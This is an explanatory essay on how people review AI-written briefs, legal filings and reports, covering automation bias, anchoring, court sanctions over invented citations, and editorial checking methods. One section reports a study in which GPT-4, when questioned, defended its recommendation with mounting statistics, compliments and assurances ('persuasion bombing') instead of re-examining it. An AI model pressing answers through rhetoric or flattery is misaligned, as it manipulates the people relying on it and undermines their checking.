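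The bids did not differ significantly between failures on simple diagrams and failures on complicated ones. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to worry people more, as they usually do when a person makes them. The bids measure only how willing people were to use the tool, not how carefully they would have checked its diagrams. AI reviewers can also become less careful. When Lijo told one that 3% of drafts were wrong instead of the true 30%, it looked up about seven fewer lines per draft.

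People who skip checks also miss the errors that would give them a reason to start checking again. An analyst who stops opening the filings stops finding wrong figures, so the AI system seems more reliable than it is. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that such users never "get to the ground truth" and so have no reason to question the tool. A client's complaint might correct the impression, but clients may not check the figures either.

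A more reliable system usually still means fewer errors for the client. The number of errors that reach the client is the total number of errors multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. Suppose an AI system puts a wrong figure in 20 of every 100 briefs and a reviewer misses 20% of them, so 4 faulty briefs go out. If a better system makes errors in only 5 briefs, the client is worse off only if the reviewer misses more than 80% of them. Wolfe and colleagues' searchers likewise missed a larger share of the tools as tools became rarer, but fewer tools in all.

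A better AI system can still lead to worse results if its remaining errors are more serious. Developers are likely to remove the most obvious errors first, such as dead links and impossible totals, which leaves a larger share of plausible ones, such as revenue from the wrong quarter. Companies may also respond to a better system by giving it harder work or cancelling the second review. The danger is greatest when people assume that a reviewer who found 80% of last year's errors will find 80% of this year's.

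### Anchoring on the draft

People who have seen an answer tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A draft can anchor a reviewer to its numbers, and also to its choice of relevant facts and its reading of the question. If a draft says Company B earned $500 million last quarter, an analyst is more likely to ask whether that looks reasonable than to ask what the company earned, as they would without a draft, and a wrong figure can easily look reasonable.

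Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group shows how much a plausible answer can mislead experts. They ran it in 2023 and published it in a journal in March 2026. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's D3 institute, where several of the researchers work, summarises the results. Some consultants had no AI, some had OpenAI's GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

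The researchers designed one assignment, a brand strategy case, so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet suggested one answer, but clues in the interview notes showed it was wrong. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clues. Among consultants without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the introduction. The introduction may have made people more confident in the tool, but the experiment does not establish why that group did worse.

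The consultants had good reason to expect useful help. On a different assignment, inventing and marketing a new product, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. They had no indication of which kind of task they were facing. A current model might well notice the clues that GPT-4 missed, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often AI misleads consultants today, but better evidence of what experts do when a convincing answer is wrong.

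Anchoring is only one possible explanation for the result. Some consultants may have trusted GPT-4 more than their own judgment, and others may have skipped the interview notes because they already had an answer. The consultants also worked with the tool throughout rather than reviewing a finished draft. Which explanation is right may not matter much to a manager, because in each case the consultant did not use the interview notes, which contained the clue.

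### Too little knowledge or time

Reviewers who know more have their own idea of the answer, so a wrong suggestion is more likely to seem odd to them. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a newer simulation in which the odds of automation bias among the more highly trained doctors were about a tenth of those among the less trained. The sample included only 20 trainee doctors, and the researchers want larger studies to confirm an effect of that size.

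Even so, the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Expertise doesn't help much either when a wrong figure is plausible and a reviewer can only find the error by checking the filing. People who rely on AI for years may also lose some of their expertise.

Time pressure makes all of this worse, mainly because reviewers can less easily spare the time to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to an AI system as its output gets harder to verify independently. Direct evidence on deadlines at work is scarcer. In *Do Employees Double-Check AI?*, Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana (2026) propose an experiment that would vary the time available and use computer logs to record whether people check invented citations, but they have not yet reported results.

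Lack of effort does not seem to be the only reason reviewers miss errors. Scientific American reports that Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School gave some participants cash for correct answers and feedback after each item. Both practices reduced how often people followed faulty AI answers, but neither stopped it. The researchers call the underlying habit of leaving the thinking entirely to the AI system "cognitive surrender".

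### Asking the AI system to justify itself

A reviewer who has a doubt but little time will often ask the AI system about it. Randazzo and colleagues studied this, again with Boston Consulting Group staff and GPT-4. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, they logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who were choosing which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. The 72 appear to be those who tried to validate the output.

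GPT-4 rarely re-examined its recommendation when a consultant questioned it. It usually responded first by repeating the recommendation with more statistics and supporting detail. If the consultant persisted, the replies included apologies, compliments and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of calculations, claims to credibility and friendly language. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing". It left the consultant with much more text to evaluate but no new evidence.

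Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business case may have had no single correct answer, in which case GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong to keep its recommendation. He also points out that people defend their answers when asked to validate them, and that language models imitate how people respond. His objection weakens the claim that GPT-4's justifications led the consultants into errors. The justifications are still a poor check, because when a model justifies good and bad answers alike, the reader can't use its justifications to tell them apart.

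Other research has found the opposite behaviour. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which a simple "Are you sure?" made models change their answers, including correct ones, and their accuracy fell. A reviewer who asks this question and gets a new revenue figure therefore cannot assume that it is better than the first. GPT-4 may have persisted because its task was a business recommendation, which leaves more room for argument than a question with a short answer.

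Newer models respond more sensibly to pressure on some questions. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) analyses 103,939 replies from eight models under various kinds of pressure. The models abandoned well-established facts in only 1.3% of cases. On logic puzzles, they accepted a wrong answer more often when refuting it took more clues. Most concessions on hard questions came from models that could not reliably solve those questions. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a challenge with no new information helped models correct themselves if they had room to reason before answering.

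A follow-up question may therefore improve an answer from a current model, particularly one that reasons at length, but the reviewer cannot tell from the reply alone whether it did. Asking for the filing, page and column behind the revenue figure is more useful, as long as the reviewer then opens the filing. The evidence is in the filing rather than the reply, so the reviewer will find out if the reference is wrong.

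### Warnings

Many AI products carry a general warning that the system can make mistakes, but it seems to have very little effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other. They changed their answer 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it. Because most students ignored the advice even without the warning, it could not have reduced the number of changed answers by much, and it might have more effect on people who trust AI too much.

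More specific warnings work better, but only for the task they cover. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both. According to Scientific American, students who had read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some said they checked less because of the time limit, which the researchers had set to imitate a deadline.

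A warning can also lower people's trust in AI without making them less likely to be misled by it. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,223 people in total. Warning people beforehand lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally, but a misleading article still influenced their reasoning about as much. Correcting the article's claims afterwards reduced its influence, and only the combination of warning and correction removed it entirely. The claims in a faulty brief may likewise keep influencing readers who have been warned, which is a reason to correct the particular figure instead of telling people to be sceptical of the whole document.

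*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), makes distinctions that fit these results. A person may be sceptical without checking, check without finding the error, or find nothing and rely on the answer anyway. General warnings mainly affect scepticism. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, and the review cites research in which this helped people verify errors in three kinds of task. For the three-company brief, "check that revenue is from the three-month column" is probably more useful than "AI can make mistakes". The evidence for this is still limited, and most of the studies measured only whether people relied on the answer, so it is often unclear which step failed.

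The best recent result comes from attaching a warning to each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

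Physicians received the two pieces of information together, so the trial can't show which one helped, but the traffic light is more likely to have helped because it showed them where to look. Its ratings came from three other AI models, so it could give a wrong recommendation a green light and make physicians more likely to miss the error. Physicians might also eventually trust the light as much as they had trusted ChatGPT.

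### Answering first

Anchoring should affect reviewers less if they form their own answer before seeing the AI system's. The medical students in Kıyak and colleagues' trial all answered first, and they gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.15 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average in earlier research on advice was 0.30. But no group saw the advice first, so the low weight may have had other causes. And because both diagnoses were defensible, resisting the advice wasn't necessarily right.

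Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ways of presenting an AI system's suggestions to people choosing ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these methods led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. People liked the more effective methods less, which may be why few office tools include them.

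Answering before seeing the machine's answer doesn't prevent errors if people give up their own answer as soon as the two differ. In a simulated drone-warfare task that Scientific American describes, participants classified images as civilians or enemy combatants, and a robot then gave its opinion. The participants' first answers were mostly right and the robot's opinions were random, yet people reversed their decision in most cases where the robot disagreed. Unlike these participants, an analyst whose figure differs from the draft's can open the filing to see which is right. Answering first is useful mainly because it reveals a disagreement that someone can then settle.

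Reviewers sometimes already have independent knowledge to check the output against. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who dictated the note or saw the patient can remember what happened, and a misheard word often looks strange. These reviewers did much better than the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study, though the errors were of a different kind.

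Preparing a complete answer before reading the AI's draft would use up most of the time that AI saves. For the brief, an analyst could instead look up one or two figures and list what the client needs beforehand. The figures would help the analyst catch wrong numbers, and the list would help with omissions and misread questions. No experiment cited here tests this shorter version, so it is unknown how much of the benefit remains.

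### Explanations and cheaper checks

An AI system's explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, since it may make the answer feel complete without helping the reader check it. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, rate the answers more highly and ask fewer follow-up questions. Source citations, which give readers somewhere to check, reduced reliance on wrong answers.

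Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explain these mixed results as a trade-off between effort and reward. They asked people to solve mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI system, some of which were wrong. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they were given an explanation, because using it took less work than solving the maze. When the explanation was harder to understand, people used it less and accepted more wrong suggestions. They accepted fewer when the bonus for correct answers was larger.

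Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice, since people seem to weigh the effort of a check against its benefit to them. This explains why warnings have little effect, as they don't make the check any easier. Reducing the effort may help, and a company can do so by, for instance, linking each figure in the brief to its place in the filing. If the figure instead comes with two fluent paragraphs on how the AI system calculated it, the reviewer has more to read and still has to find the filing.

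The maze experiments used simulated advice and predate today's AI products, but newer evidence is mostly consistent with their results. The Boston University students checked less under a deadline, Shaw and Nave's participants deferred less when they were paid for correct answers, and Qazi and colleagues' physicians did better with a signal that showed them where to focus. The effort of checking is unlikely to be the only cause of missed errors, since some deference remained even with cash and feedback, and a reviewer who is sure the draft is right has no reason to check it even when checking is easy.

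## How is a careful editorial review done?

In a careful editorial review, a reviewer compares each important claim in a draft with its source and records what they find. Magazines, law firms, translation agencies and software teams developed methods for this long before AI, because they too were responsible for drafts that someone else had written. The methods differ, but most require the reviewer to check something besides the draft.

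### Fact-checking

The journalist Brooke Borel describes how magazines check facts in *The Chicago Guide to Fact-Checking* (2016). The writer hands over the article with notes on where each fact came from. A checker who did not write the article goes through it line by line and marks everything that could be true or false, including names, dates, figures, quotations and claims about causes. The checker then traces each item to a source, preferably the original document or the person concerned, and records the result. If nobody can support a claim, the editor cuts or softens it. Newspapers have less time, so reporters usually check their own facts and editors ask questions.

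Marking the claims slows the checker down. "Company A, the largest of the three, earned $31 million last quarter" looks like one statement but contains at least four claims: the amount is $31 million, it covers last quarter, it is net income, and no other company in the brief is larger. Someone who reads the sentence without marking its claims may check only the amount.

AI output usually comes without a writer's notes, and if it includes references, the checker still has to open them. In 2023, the Associated Press told its journalists to treat anything from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material".

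Extensive editing can't replace checking quotations against their sources. In 2026, Rosenbaum found that 26 quotations in a book he had written about AI and truth did not hold up. The book had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but the process of tracing each quotation to a recording or publication had failed (Rosenbaum, 2026, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*). Editors can improve a sentence many times without asking whether the person it quotes ever said it.

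In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list on which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. A freelancer had used AI to write the list and had not checked it. A syndication company supplied it to the newspaper in a supplement, and the newspaper's journalists did not review it. Any of them could have found the problem with a simple search for the titles. Newsrooms have kept making such mistakes. Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI* (2026) reports that the Washington Sun replaced at least one article entirely with an editor's note.

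Consulting firms have had similar trouble. The errors in Deloitte Australia's report for the federal government included invented academic references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed them because the report credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of. Deloitte later issued a corrected version and repaid part of its fee. In June 2026, Hale reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* that KPMG had published AI hallucinations, or material made up by an AI system, in a report on AI.

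### Citation checking in law

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and a careful lawyer checks that each case exists, says what the brief claims, and hasn't been overturned by a later court. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches each kind of error with a way to catch it. A free lookup tool can catch a fake case, but a lawyer has to read the decision carefully to find that a real case doesn't support the argument. To find overturned decisions, lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case.

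Hicks adds a fourth type of error, a weak argument, such as one that makes a concession the client did not need to make. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey, which found that even the strongest models sometimes make such concessions or drop good arguments from earlier filings. Lookup tools and citators won't find these errors, because the citations may all be correct. The reviewer has to know the client and the case, just as someone reviewing a business brief has to know what the client asked for.

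Checking that a cited source exists is the easiest step to automate, but a false citation can still lead to a real document. In *Davis v. Marion County Superior Court Juvenile Detention Center* (2025), a federal court in Indiana looked up a database number cited in a brief and found an unrelated New York case. The checker therefore has to compare the case name, court and date as well as the number.

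Even legal databases have contained a fake case. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and attached one of the fakes to his opinion as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both major US legal research services copied the fake case's full text into their databases, added links from it to other fake cases, and removed the text within days. Both have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation.

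Courts have started adding parts of this check to their rules. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rules to require verification that the legal authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". Some New York judges require parties to disclose their use of generative AI and certify that they have reviewed and verified the parts it drafted, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). The Florida wording is more useful as an instruction because lawyers have to check the source to confirm that an authority exists, whereas they could say they "reviewed" a page after only reading it.

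### How checks fail in court

*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, provides an unusually detailed account of a failed review. Five lawyers signed two briefs, and none of them checked the citations. The court asked each lawyer to explain what they had done.

The lawyer who wrote most of the text had asked ChatGPT for supporting cases. In one prompt, he told it to act as a judge and write an order in his side's favour. He said he had meant to check the results, but that two of his relatives were seriously ill and he either forgot or thought he had already done it. A junior lawyer added exhibit numbers and suggested corrections to typos. Two others never read the briefs, and one of them was abroad on holiday.

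The fifth was local counsel, a lawyer based in the district who must also sign what out-of-state lawyers file there. He received the drafts on the day they were due and read both in full. He checked no citations, because none of them "drew [his] attention". He had read carefully enough to correct an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, but the invented citations were complete and looked normal, so careful reading alone was not enough to catch them.

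The errors in the main brief needed different checks:

| Error in the Kansas brief | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|
| A case that did not exist | A lookup of the citation |
| A quotation that did not appear in the real case cited | A search for the quoted words in the decision |
| A genuine quotation credited to the wrong case | The same search |
| A real case that pointed against the argument | A reading of the relevant passage |

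The opposing side's lawyers did check the citations and gave the court a table of the false ones. The judge held that everyone who signs a filing must make a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on and cannot delegate that duty. She sanctioned four of the lawyers in proportion to their roles but released the junior one from further sanctions because his superiors had told him not to review the substance. One of the firms had banned AI, but the lawyer who used ChatGPT worked elsewhere.

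In a similar case, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct by filing a brief with authorities that AI had invented, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Two received $3,000 sanctions. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. A final reviewer who gets a draft hours before the deadline may have time to read it but not to open its sources. A firm can prevent this by setting an earlier deadline for the reviewer's copy, or by asking the court for more time, which the Kansas lawyers apparently never discussed.

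Other judges have been less forgiving of local counsel. Legal Tech Monitor's *A Pox on Everyone's House* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Mississippi disqualified all the lawyers on both sides of a case, including local counsel, over invented citations they had not verified.

On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four nonexistent cases in a lawsuit against the city. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), the city's lawyers pointed out the problem about two weeks after the filing, and a federal court told her to produce the cases or explain why she could not. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing, she offered three other cases with different dates, courts or names, and admitted using AI only when the judge asked. The court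 also found that her brief misrepresented seven real cases.

The suspension also covered dishonesty and neglect of other clients, including a couple who won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, so it doesn't show how courts punish a missed check alone. The federal court's penalty for the brief itself was $7,500. Still, she had several chances to open the sources after someone else identified the errors.

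When a quotation turns out to be false, the reviewer needs to return to the source and check whether the claim is true without it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that his court filing attributed nonexistent quotations to real cases. His correction removed the quotation marks but still described the decisions inaccurately. He led the AI subcommittee of a firm that had written rules on AI and had trained over 200 staff. The judge fined him $2,500 and did not sanction the firm.

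Revising a document after a careful check can also introduce new errors. The Daily Record (2026) reports that the managing partners of an employment law firm promised to stop using an AI tool to revise documents that contain case citations. By then they had filed at least five briefs in which opposing lawyers or judges found bogus quotations. Anyone who uses AI to shorten or polish a checked document should compare the new version with the old one or recheck the affected claims.

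### How common the failures are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of such cases. His database had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by an AI system (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Most of this material is fake citations. Most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. The lawyer Matthew Lee counts 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

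The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had recorded 117 in the fourth when it was little more than half over, so that figure is hard to compare with the others. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Lawyers may also have become more careful, or judges may comment on fewer of the errors they find.

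These counts can't show how often lawyers miss errors, since nobody knows how many invented citations have escaped notice. Sobel, Liu and Park tried to measure the rate directly in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), they found that about 6% of citations were defective every year, with no spike in invalid citations after generative AI became common. Many of the 6% are probably harmless slips that still lead a reader to the right case, and the researchers say it is very hard to tell AI inventions from human mistakes at that scale. They conclude that courts should treat citation errors the same way whether a person or AI made them.

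Reviewers should also check claims that a colleague typed, because a person can copy a figure from the wrong column as easily as an AI system can.

### Revising machine translation

Translators had to decide how thoroughly to correct machine output well before other office workers did. They call correcting machine translations post-editing and distinguish two levels. After light post-editing, the text only has to be comprehensible, so the translator leaves clumsy sentences alone. After full post-editing, it should be comparable to a human translation. At both levels, the translator keeps as much of the machine's wording as possible. The international standard ISO 18587, published in 2017, sets requirements for full post-editing and describes light post-editing in an annex.

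With these levels, the client has to state in advance what the text is for. A company might want light post-editing for a supplier's email that three employees will read, and full post-editing for a safety manual. Even in light post-editing, the translator still has to correct a wrong dose or a missing "not", because readers can understand such a sentence and still come to harm. An office that adopts the same idea might tolerate awkward wording in an internal brief, but not wrong figures.

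Translators also distinguish reading from comparing. In ISO 17100, the general standard for translation services, "revision" means comparing the translation with the original, and "review" means reading the translation alone. The standard requires revision by a second person but makes review optional. Reading alone can miss an omitted paragraph, because the rest of the translation may still read well. In the Kansas case, local counsel did what a translator would call a review, but the court expected something closer to a revision.

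### Software inspection

In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM published a method for finding errors in a program before anyone runs it. An inspection team usually had four members: a moderator, the program's designer, the programmer and a tester. They first learned what the program was for, then each studied the material alone. At a meeting, one member explained it piece by piece while the others looked for errors, using lists of common mistakes. They recorded each error but did not discuss how to fix it. The author then made the corrections, and the moderator confirmed that all of them were complete.

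The last step, follow-up, is easy to omit in an office. For example, a reviewer writes "check this figure" in the margin, the analyst changes it, and nobody checks the new figure. Fagan's moderator had to follow up each error. A similar follow-up might have caught the court correction that removed only the quotation marks.

Modern pull request reviews are usually much lighter, often with one reviewer who reads the change alone and comments when convenient. Few teams could hold a four-person meeting about every AI-written change, but teams can still assign separate roles, record errors and confirm fixes.

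### Reviewing the three-company brief

Suppose a client is choosing which of three companies to invest in and has asked for figures from the latest quarter, the three months to June. The AI system drafts this table:

| Company | Revenue | Net income | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $940 million | $31 million | 10% |
| B | $500 million | $45 million | 9% |
| C | $300 million | $36 million | 15% |

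Three sentences follow it: "Company A has more revenue than the other two combined. Company B expects its margin to improve, according to its June investor presentation. Company C has the best margin and is therefore the strongest business."

The reviewer starts with the client's request, before reading the draft closely. The client asked for the latest quarter, so annual figures would be wrong even if they were accurate. The reviewer also checks whether any of the companies has filed a newer quarterly report, and writes down what an investor would want to know, such as whether the profits are likely to continue.

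Next, the reviewer lists the claims: the nine figures, the period they cover, and the statements in the three sentences. The last sentence contains two claims, because a company with the best margin need not be the strongest business. The reviewer then ranks the claims by how much harm an error would do. The claim about Company C comes first, since the client might invest because of it, and the three margins come next because that claim depends on them. The forecast for Company B also ranks high. Company A's revenue matters less for this decision, and the exact rounding hardly matters.

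With the list ready, the reviewer opens the filings from the regulator's website rather than through the draft's links. Company A's income statement has one column for three months and another for six. The $940 million is in the six-month column, and revenue for the quarter was $460 million. The reviewer also looks for Company B's investor presentation and finds that the company did not publish one in June. Unless another source supports the forecast, it must be cut, because deleting only the reference would leave an unsupported claim in the brief.

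The reviewer needs to recalculate the margins, because companies do not always print them in their filings. Company A had operating income of $46 million on revenue of $460 million, which gives 10%, as the draft says. Company B's operating income was $60 million, which gives 12%. The draft says 9% because the AI system divided net income by revenue. Company C's operating income was $45 million, so its 15% is correct.

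A reviewer who stopped after checking every number in the table would miss the most important problem. To find what an investor needs, the reviewer also has to read the notes and the management's discussion in each filing. Company C's operating income includes a $24 million gain from selling a building. Without it, operating income would be $21 million and the margin would be 7%. The brief should report the 15% margin and explain the sale, because the gain won't recur.

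The reviewer reads the conclusion last, once the figures are right, because a reviewer who approved it earlier might not go back to it. "Company A has more revenue than the other two combined" matched the draft's table, but the correct figures are $460 million for Company A and $800 million for the other two combined. Company C still has the highest reported margin, but calling it the strongest business is hard to defend when its margin would be 7% without the sale and Company B's is 12%.

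| Defect in the draft | Step that catches it |
|---|---|
| Six months' revenue for Company A | Opening the filing |
| Invented presentation for Company B | Looking for the source |
| Company B's margin based on net income | Recalculating |
| No mention of Company C's building sale | Looking for what is missing |
| Wrong comparison of revenues | Reading the conclusion last |
| Weak claim that Company C is strongest | Reading the conclusion last |

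Finally, the reviewer records who checked what. An entry might read, "Company A revenue, $460 million, June quarterly report, income statement, three-month column, corrected, J.S." Another person can repeat that check in a minute, and an empty row shows that nobody has done it. The manager could not tell from "Reviewed by J.S." at the bottom of the page whether J.S. had opened a filing. With a record like this, the five Kansas lawyers could have seen before filing that nobody had checked the cases.

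### Do checklists, second readers and signatures work?

The evidence for these practices is mixed, and little of it comes from reviews of AI-written documents. Fagan reported that inspections of one program at the insurance company Aetna found 82% of the errors discovered during development and the first six months of use. In another comparison, inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code reviewed less formally. But these results come from a few projects, and Fagan was reporting on his own method. They also apply to the whole procedure, so they can't show which part helped.

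Checklists seem to work best when they tell people exactly what to do. In 1995, Porter, Votta and Basili had graduate students look for faults in software requirements. Students with a general checklist found no more faults than those who searched in their own way, but students who each followed a specific procedure for one kind of fault found about 35% more. Later repetitions of the experiment had mixed results. If the finding holds for office work, "find the three-month column and copy its revenue here" is a better instruction than "check the figures".

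Hospital studies suggest that requiring a checklist does not always improve results. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after they introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues found no significant reduction in deaths at 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted such checklists. Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist, so other changes may explain part of the difference. Some Ontario teams may also have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

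A second reader may add less than managers expect. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that two people in a flight simulator were about as likely as one to make errors because of automation bias. In Porter, Votta and Basili's experiment, review meetings brought no net improvement, because reviewers found about as many new faults together as they dropped from their individual lists. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give medicines to children in hospital. In most double checks, the first nurse had told the second what to expect, and these checks were not measurably better than a single check.

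These results do not rule out a benefit from truly independent checks. For the brief, the second reader could receive the client's request and the filings, then look up the key figures before seeing the first reader's results. The Kansas lawyers, by contrast, each relied on someone else's work.

There is even less evidence for named sign-off. In a related experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer automation errors when they expected to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. This suggests that responsibility can make people more careful, at least in a short experiment. But US lawyers already sign their filings and risk sanctions, and Sobel, Liu and Park still found defects in about 6% of citations. It is impossible to tell from these data whether the rate would be higher without signatures.

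A signature at least settles who must answer for an error, which is a good reason to require one even if it prevents few errors. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court held a government lawyer responsible for the authorities in his brief "regardless of how they came to appear" there. Some people repeat their mistakes even after being held to account. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court that he would not cite another invented case, then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

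Several other parts of the method are supported mainly by custom and common sense. Magazines have marked claims line by line for decades, but this practice seems to be based more on experience than on controlled trials. The same is true of ranking claims by harm and reading the conclusion last. The case for opening the source is much stronger, because some defects can't be seen without it.

### The cost of a full review

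A full review takes too long to apply to everything equally. An analyst who checks every claim in a fifty-page report may lose all the time that AI saved, and a manager who demands a full review of every email will soon find people pretending to comply. Magazines can justify their method partly because they publish few articles and a serious error can lead to a lawsuit.

Reviewers usually rank claims by risk and spend most of their time on those that could do the most harm. Quotations rank high because they attribute words to a real person. Figures that decide a payment, statements about health or law, and any claim on which the conclusion depends also rank high. Quick checks can still cover everything. For example, software can test whether all two hundred references in a report exist, which leaves the reviewer time to read the ten that matter most.

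Editors can also delete a claim that is not worth checking. If nobody needs the sentence about Company B's forecast, removing it is quicker than searching for support. Because AI systems produce extra detail so easily, this can often save a reviewer a good deal of time, and it gives the client a shorter brief.

A reviewer who ranks claims may misjudge which ones matter. The building sale was not on the list of claims because the draft never mentioned it. A reviewer can reduce this risk by starting from the client's decision instead of the draft, and by checking a few low-ranked claims at random. If several turn out to be wrong, the rest need checking too. How many to check depends on the time available and how much harm an error could do.

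Rules sometimes set a minimum for checking. The Kansas court quoted an earlier ruling that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, so a busy lawyer cannot skip the less important cases. The lawyer can still read the most important cases more closely than the rest, or cite fewer cases. Where no such rule applies, the reviewer can tell the client which claims nobody has checked.

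## What does formal evaluation show that editorial review does not, and the reverse?

Editorial review can make one AI-written brief fit to send, but it reveals little about the next one. A reviewer who finds six months' revenue labeled "quarter" can't tell from that brief whether the AI system picks the wrong column once in five briefs or once in five hundred. Formal evaluation can estimate that rate, but it seldom catches a defect nobody wrote a rule for, even one a reader would notice at once.

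Judging a system by one output is risky. Perrett and colleagues got twenty scripts from a single prompt, and eight of them did about as well as middling entries in the 2016 competition for statisticians from which the data came. Someone who asked for one script and happened to get one of those eight would have had no reason to suspect that the same request could also produce wildly wrong estimates.

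### How a team builds an evaluation

A team that writes company briefs every week already has most of the material it needs for a test. It starts by collecting real client requests, perhaps 400 of them, including vague and unusual ones, such as a request about a company whose financial year ends in January. Requests that staff invent for a test tend to be clearer than the ones clients send. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers the Remote Labor Index more realistic than two other published tests of office work, APEX-Agents and GDPval, because its tasks come from real freelance projects, while experts devised the tasks in the other two.

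Perrett and colleagues warn that a model may have seen published test questions and their answers in training, which makes a high score less impressive. Old company filings carry a similar risk, so filings from the latest quarters make better test material. The team should also set some requests aside while it adjusts its prompts, or it may end up with prompts that suit the test and little else.

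Next, someone who knows the work reads about a hundred outputs against the filings, notes what is wrong with each and sorts the notes into types of failure. Hamel Husain, a consultant who helps software teams with evaluation, gives an example in *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (2025). The makers of an AI assistant for apartment landlords read its conversations and found that it failed 66% of the time when a customer asked for something like a tour in two weeks. After they wrote tests for dates and worked on the problem, the success rate rose from 33% to 95%. These are a consultant's figures about a client, but a general helpfulness score is unlikely to have revealed the problem with dates.

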